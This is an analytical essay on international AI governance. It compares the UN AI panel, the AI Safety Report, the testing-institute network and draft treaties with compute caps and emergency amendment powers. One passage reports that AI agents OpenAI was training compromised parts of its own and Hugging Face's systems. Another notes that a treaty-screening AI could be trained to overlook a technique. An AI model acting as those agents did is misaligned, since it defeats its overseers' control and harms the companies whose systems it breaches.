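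The stricter a text's duties, the harder it generally is to change. The AI Act is the one large exception. It has the strictest duties but is easy to change, because the EU had lawmaking institutions long before it had an AI law. States founding a new AI body would not have that advantage, and might have to choose between the OECD's quick but non-binding revisions and the convention's vetoes.

The two treaties also have almost no signatories in common. The United States has signed the convention but not the WAICO agreement, and China has signed the WAICO agreement but not the convention. Of the 37 WAICO signatories that SESEC names, only Georgia has also signed the convention. However well either treaty provides for amendment, its amendments would therefore not bind one of the two leading AI powers.

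Expertise is the easiest of these gaps to fill, since the convention's Conference and WAICO's Council could both arrange for advice without a treaty amendment. They could also use reports from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. But someone would still have to turn those reports into proposed rules. In the EU, the Commission's staff have that job and the legal power to do it, while neither treaty gives its secretariat a similar job or power.

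## The record so far: expert bodies on AI

Since 2020, governments have set up at least four international bodies to study or test AI, none of them by treaty. The newest is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report 120 days after its first meeting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual template for such bodies, takes six to seven years to complete an assessment. The AI bodies are much faster, but they rely on companies for most of their evidence about the newest models, and governments can easily change or abandon them.

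### The UN panel's founding rules

The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, founded the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size at 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments.

The UN Secretary-General held an open call for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and recommended a list of members for the General Assembly to appoint. The call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China together have only four of the 40 members. According to the panel (2026), the two countries have 90% of the computing power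 in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The limit stops either country from dominating the panel, but it also leaves little room for people from the countries where companies build the most capable models.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and members must keep doing so. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures. It also has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a question, whereas the ozone treaty's technology panel has one.

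The panel produces an annual summary report, and thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days created by the same resolution. The panel must produce work that is useful for policy but doesn't recommend any particular policy, and it cannot set or enforce rules.

The panel also cannot study military AI, and it takes this to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military. This boundary is awkward because the same model can help both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme. Some of the dangers that would matter most to an oversight body are therefore partly outside the mandate of the only standing UN body that regularly assesses AI.

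The Assembly could widen that mandate with another resolution, which no state would have to ratify. The panel is therefore easier to adapt or close than any treaty body. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review in September 2027, about 19 months after its members began serving.

All 40 terms end on the same day, 11 February 2029, so the panel could lose all its experienced members at once. Replacing 13 or 14 members each year would bring in recent expertise without that risk.

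### Who objected

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members for the AI panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN member states did not vote.

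The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, the United States also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had not been transparent in choosing the members. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

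The panel has no authority over any state or company, so the objection about authority is weak. The complaint about selection is more reasonable. UN bodies reduced 2,600 applications to 40 names, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one expert without voting against the other 39.

The vote shows that a majority of states can create an expert body over the objections of the leading AI power. But this was possible because the panel imposes no duties. The same majority could not have given the panel a right to inspect American companies.

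### From first meeting to first brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, more than six months after the resolution that created it. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, so the UN spent longer choosing the members than the members spent writing their first report. The report cites data on AI companies from 28 May, less than five weeks before its release. The ozone panel, by comparison, stops accepting new papers seven months before publication.

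The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, for the second Dialogue. Ten months between reports is still long for a subject that changes this fast, and the panel can publish only briefs before then.

In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for its briefs. Its first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, instead analysed events between May and July, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing compromised parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published the brief on 21 September, at most about twelve weeks later, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. According to the brief's page, this is an "advance unedited version", to be followed by updated ones.

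This is good evidence that the panel can change its agenda and publish quickly, but weaker evidence that it could do so on any subject. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two co-chairs, has worked for years on the loss of human control over AI, so a brief on another subject, such as AI in the courts, might have taken much longer. Briefs also go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

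Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) soon criticised the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that it treats a company's poor security and oversight as a puzzle about machine behaviour, and gives too little weight to legal liability. The critics and the panel differ partly in emphasis. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel described the immediate lesson as a neglect of basic cybersecurity, though it considered the agents' goals a graver concern. The critics also ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. That would be easier to answer if the panel published how it ranks subjects.

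### What government approval adds

At the IPCC, scientists assess the evidence, but governments help choose the questions, review drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence until the others agree to change it.

Government approval gives climate findings authority, because a government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation as the opinion of foreign scientists. The AI panel's findings lack this approval, and the United States, having voted against appointing the panel's members, can ignore the findings with little diplomatic consequence.

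Getting governments to approve a report takes time and compromise over its wording. If an AI panel had started a six-year assessment when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it would not finish until late 2028. Approval would take up only a small part of that time, since governments normally approve a summary in a session of a week or two, after years of drafting and review. An AI panel could therefore probably add an approval session and still report every year if governments were willing to compromise, which they may not be. Oweke notes that IPCC approvals have become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

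A proposal from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have used a different voting rule to avoid deadlock. An advisory council could have amended the report's wording if two-thirds of its members supported each change. The council would also have approved the final text by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. This rule removes the single-country veto, but it lets a large political majority rewrite a finding that the scientists consider correct.

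The General Assembly chose not to require approval. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so they could offer guidance on how to run it, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution left the panel's working methods largely unsettled, so the panel's leaders had to write them. Britain asked the members to publish these procedures, including how they would handle disagreements.

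The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. This helps 40 people finish a report in four months, but readers can't tell which points the members disputed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want it to set out competing views and the strength of the evidence for each. That seems better than a vote by governments, because it would show ministers where the science is uncertain without letting them change the findings.

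### Updates between annual reports

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, began at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed in October and November 2025, because AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. The second full report came out in February 2026.

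The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shows why updating the January report was useful. It found that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. A reader with only the January report would have missed more than half of these companies.

The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* lets governments advise on the report but not veto its contents. The nations that attended the Bletchley summit nominate representatives, who comment on drafts and advise the chair. The chair and writers consider the comments and decide what to include.

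| Body | Full assessment | Faster publications | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Every six to seven years | Special reports on single subjects | Approve the summary line by line |
| UN panel on AI | Every year | Thematic briefs | Appoint the members, with no say over the text |
| International AI Safety Report | About every year | Key Updates | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts |

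The two AI reports agree on a lot, but they are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A government might trust the shared conclusions more if the two groups had reached them separately. But experts on the newest models are scarce, and a second group with no overlap might have been less competent.

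### A network without a treaty

Several governments have also set up institutes that test advanced models. In November 2024, institutes and AI offices from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to develop shared testing methods.

In 2025 the network and two of its leading member institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, to stress threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more commercial mission. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

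The network changed its aims at a speed that a treaty body could hardly have matched. But it was adapting mainly to a new American government, since nothing that happened in AI during 2025 made safety less relevant. The change may have been wise, because a network for measuring AI would have achieved less without the country that builds most frontier models. Members can also still use the same tests under the new name. But a body without a founding treaty has no agreed purpose that a minority of members can defend when a powerful member wants a different one.

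The OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI even more completely, though the partnership's name survived. Fifteen members launched it in June 2020 to connect AI research with policy, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. In July 2024 its members agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work. The combined partnership had 44 members, including India and others outside the OECD. The radio and telegraph unions, which had two treaties to combine, took far longer to merge.

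The merger gave the partnership a more secure home and reduced duplicated work, but it also made the partnership's future depend on an organisation that China has not joined. A researcher counting how many international bodies have ceased to exist could reasonably classify the partnership as either defunct or surviving.

In its July report, the UN panel described the network of institutes, the OECD partnership and several other forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggested a UN platform for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The description is fair, but the panel is itself a UN body, and states disagree on the remedy. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first Dialogue's co-chairs, who found that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of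 AI governance".

### What the experts can see

The UN panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, so it learns about an unreleased model only if someone with access shares results. The panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to give them, and that companies design most of the methods used to evaluate them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel can't easily avoid this, but it could mark which findings outsiders have reproduced.

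For the September brief, members had disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. That was better than relying on one company's account. But the panel cannot demand records, so even when it works quickly, it has to wait for someone to disclose an incident. If the companies had kept this one secret, the panel would have had nothing to write about.

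The national institutes have more direct access to the models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements that a developer can end. Some methods also require more than querying a model. For example, researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer grants deeper access.

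Money and staff vary just as much. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The UN panel has no laboratory, and in its resolution the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources". Its secretariat combines staff from the UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO. The 40 members meet mostly online, and Oweke notes that most were unfamiliar with UN procedure when they started.

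The panel also depends on donations. Its report lists donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions. According to Oweke, four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed.

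None of this shows capture, and the panel's first brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But outsiders cannot check for smaller effects without knowing who has which interests. Tucker and colleagues propose publishing each member's declaration, setting up a committee that can make members withdraw from a question, and pooling donations so that no donor pays for a particular report.

A fixed share of the UN's regular budget would make the panel less dependent on donors. But the Assembly's budget committee usually works by consensus, so the United States could obstruct that funding more easily than it could stop the appointment of the panel's members.

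## Proposals: designs for a future AI agency

The UN panel can report on AI every year, but it cannot set a binding rule or enter a data centre. Researchers have proposed agencies that could do both. No state has tried these designs, so they show only what researchers think is possible. Most do not specify how members would change the rules later. One exception is a complete treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI.

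### One body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other institutions to ask whether one organisation should oversee AI. A central body has more influence, even outside its own field. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching the World Trade Organization's rules. A central body also costs less to run and to take part in. Several separate bodies would each have to hire scarce specialists, and small states and campaign groups would have to attend all of their meetings.

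But central bodies are slow to set up. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered services and patents, so the number of countries explains only some of the delay. If a central body fails, everything it oversees is affected at once, and if it survives without achieving much, it can block better efforts. Centralization could make capture easier or harder, because lobbyists need to win over only one body, but only powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to many separate ones.

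Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of the design matter most, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than having none. They mention periodic renegotiation, sunset clauses and adding new parts over time as ways to avoid lock-in. They deliberately take no position on details such as who should vote on changes or how quickly.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues divided the work among four possible institutions. A commission would build expert agreement, an organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership would spread access to AI, and a joint project would do safety research. Members could then redesign one institution without renegotiating the others. Governments have since created a UN panel that resembles the commission, and national testing institutes share some research. China's new organisation, WAICO, has part of the role of spreading access.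 Nobody has built the organisation that would set and monitor standards for frontier models.

Governments have therefore ended up with several bodies so far, perhaps without meaning to. The UN's leadership seems comfortable with this. Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead calls for a system centred on the UN. Chinese and foreign researchers wrote it with contributions from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

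In 2024, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas proposed a framework convention as a compromise, with a wide scope and some specific duties from the start. The wide scope would let members add protocols on new dangers without first enlarging the mandate, and the specific duties would give members obligations in the meantime. But a protocol normally needs ratification, so this structure is better for adding a subject than for changing a number quickly. Wasil and colleagues, who compared nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, also recommended ways to adapt to technical change, along with strong verification and a balance of power between states. These aims can conflict, because powerful states usually want a balance of power to include vetoes, which can block adaptation.

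### A treaty with numbers in it

Few proposals include treaty text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much longer and includes notes on each article.

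The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The limit is 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. A developer planning a run above 10²² operations must first hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips at a declared and monitored site.

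Proposed limits vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bilge that would let a joint international laboratory use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 25 times MIRI's limit. Proposals with the same number can also differ in effect. *Taking control* (2023) started from 10²⁴, as MIRI did, but expected an international consortium to update the figure. Scher and colleagues expect any fixed limit to become looser in practice as training methods improve.

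MIRI's draft therefore makes its training limits easy to change temporarily. The agreement's staff test models trained within the limits and propose changes based on the results. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change a limit immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either government can veto it.

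The draft also includes a list of approved training techniques, and any run above 10²² operations may use only those. This may do more to keep the treaty current than the emergency power, because developers can't legally use an unknown technique in a large run even if nobody has updated the limits. However, harmless improvements also have to wait for approval.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it also makes a limit that has become too loose harder to tighten, since one government can refuse to extend an emergency change. Exemptions are another weak point because they can loosen the limits without a vote. The staff can allow training runs above the ban threshold for purposes such as medical technology unless a Council member vetoes the exemption.

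*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related proposal that makes different choices. It is published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence.

| | US–China draft | Fifteen-member draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Every Council member approves | A majority of Council members present and voting approve |
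| Exempting a use from the training ban | The staff, unless a Council member vetoes it | Two-thirds of the Council |
| Amending the main text | Every Council member agrees | No member of the treaty objects |

The fifteen-member draft lets a majority update the numbers but gives every member a veto over changes to the main text. In the US–China draft, the two governments could amend the main text for everyone. Other members could only make recommendations or leave, and a state that left would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Bélanger and Morin found very few treaties that can bind states to changes they reject. France and India would probably not accept the US–China draft unless they were extremely worried about AI or under a lot of pressure.

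Both drafts schedule a review conference every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues admit may be too long. The emergency power makes the delay less serious when a number needs changing, but it can't fix a mistake in the main text.

### Promoting AI as well as restraining it

In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes an agency that would both spread the benefits of AI and set binding safety standards. It would have a fund for transferring technology to poorer countries, a shared pool of computing power, and a facility for evaluating frontier models. The design uses WAICO's name, but it is Huang's own and goes well beyond what WAICO's members signed.

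Members would start with a framework convention and add protocols as they reached agreement. Standing committees of specialists would advise them, and a council representing affected communities, developers and governments would give outsiders a formal voice. The evaluation facility and the computing pool would each have a separate protocol with its own voting rules. Huang doesn't say what those rules would be or how long a change would take.

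Promotion gives poorer countries a reason to join and stay, which a ban alone would not. Separate protocols could also keep an argument about money from blocking an update to safety tests. In shipping, an argument over a carbon charge held up unrelated pollution limits. But separate protocols could let states join the computing pool and skip the evaluations. The agency could prevent this by giving computing power only to states that accept both protocols. MIRI's draft uses a similar incentive, since only members may run large chip clusters.

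A body with both jobs also has a conflict of interest. If its success depends on how many countries receive AI, its staff may hesitate to report that a popular model is dangerous. Huang's separate facility would reduce this pressure only if it could publish its findings without approval from the people who run the fund.

### Does AI need to resemble nuclear technology?

Huang cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for both promoting and restraining a technology, and says this does not depend on AI being similar to nuclear technology. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" think the differences between the two technologies matter more. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI is software that anyone can copy. Private companies also lead AI development, and governments do not agree on its danger as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

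Advocates of controlling AI through chips reply that chips are scarce and countable. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their own limit of 16 chips is well below what they expect inspectors to find easily. Critics are wrong that AI has no countable material, but a count of chips means less than a count of uranium because a better training method makes every existing chip more dangerous. Chip controls also can't stop the spread of models whose weights are already public.

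Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. For instance, a past failure can serve as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy partly because it seemed to preserve American dominance. A treaty that gives vetoes only to the two leading AI powers could likewise seem to other countries to preserve those powers' dominance.

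Borrowing procedures still requires care. Scher and colleagues modelled their surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Their US–China draft instead requires the consent of every member of its Council, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on the two countries' intelligence services, but other members would have to trust those services. Defenders of the analogy are right that a procedure can work for a different technology, but they have to show that the copy keeps the feature that made the original work.

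### AI that helps apply the treaty

An agency with this much to check would probably use AI itself. Under MIRI's draft, somebody has to compare the full training code for every sizeable run with the list of approved techniques. AI could do a first reading, find earlier rulings on a disputed term, or help a one-person delegation follow several negotiations at once.

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 reports and ten of them contain a forbidden technique. An AI system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, about 50 reports. Staff then have to read 59 reports instead of 1,000, but one violation remains among the 941 that the system passed. If staff also read 50 of those 941, chosen at random, they have only about a 5% chance of finding it.

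The agency would become dependent on such a system. Its staff would get less practice at reading code and might not notice if the system got worse. The system would probably come from a company or country that the agency oversees, and its maker could train it to overlook a particular technique. Under a ban on large training runs, the agency might also have to keep using an old system to look for new methods.

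Using AI to interpret the treaty is riskier than using it to sort reports. If everyone relies on one system to interpret a vague clause, its reading could become the rule without any state having agreed to it. The agency could use separate systems from rival countries and send disagreements to human experts, although both systems might make the same mistake. Members should keep the power to decide what the treaty means, and staff should regularly check some cases without AI.

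### When a limit fails in six months

Suppose a new training method appears on 1 January and developers everywhere could be using it by 1 July. It saves as much computing as the transformer did, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A model that used to take 10²⁴ operations to train, MIRI's limit, now takes about 1.4 × 10²³, so the limit no longer stops anyone from building it.

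The limit on unmonitored chips fails too. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. With the new method, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 101 days. To restore the two-year delay, the agency would have to lower the limit to about two chips.

The table compares the US–China draft with Huang's design, assuming that both agencies confirm the problem on 1 March. Huang gives no procedure for changes, so we also assume that the compute limit is in a protocol that members can change the same way as the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists.

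| | US–China draft | Huang's design, with the assumed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Staff, from a whistleblower, national intelligence or a developer's request to use the method | The evaluation facility, from a model that performs better than its computing suggests |
| Who decides | The director-general, then both governments within 30 days | The members, after their council makes a recommendation |
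| When the new limit binds | 1 March | About March of the next year, or about June of that year if one member objects |
| Whom it binds | All members | Members that joined the protocol |

The US–China draft meets the July deadline four months early, while Huang's design misses it by at least eight months. Earlier detection would help both, but it wouldn't close the gap of at least a year between them. Huang's design also has no list of approved techniques, so developers could legally use the new method in the meantime.

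The fast design can still fail on 31 March. If China or the United States refuses to extend the change, the old limits return. The list of approved techniques would still forbid the method in any run above 10²² operations, but small groups of chips, where a violation is hardest to detect, would again be outside the monitored sites. Lowering the chip limit also takes time. If owners had 120 days to move their chips, as they do when the agreement first takes effect, they would finish on 29 June, long after the emergency power had expired. Article III doesn't specify whether the director-general could issue the same change again.

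Under the fifteen-member draft, no single government could end the change. If only the ten members required for a meeting attended and all of them voted, six votes would keep the new limit. But a powerful state that lost such a vote might leave the treaty.

Drafters could instead let an emergency tightening stay in force until the Council votes to cancel it, while still requiring a vote to loosen any rule. But the Council has only two governments and decides by consensus, so either one could keep a restriction on the other's companies indefinitely. A fixed period of 180 days might be easier to accept. It would give owners time to move their chips and the agency time to test the new method, and each government would still have a veto at the end.
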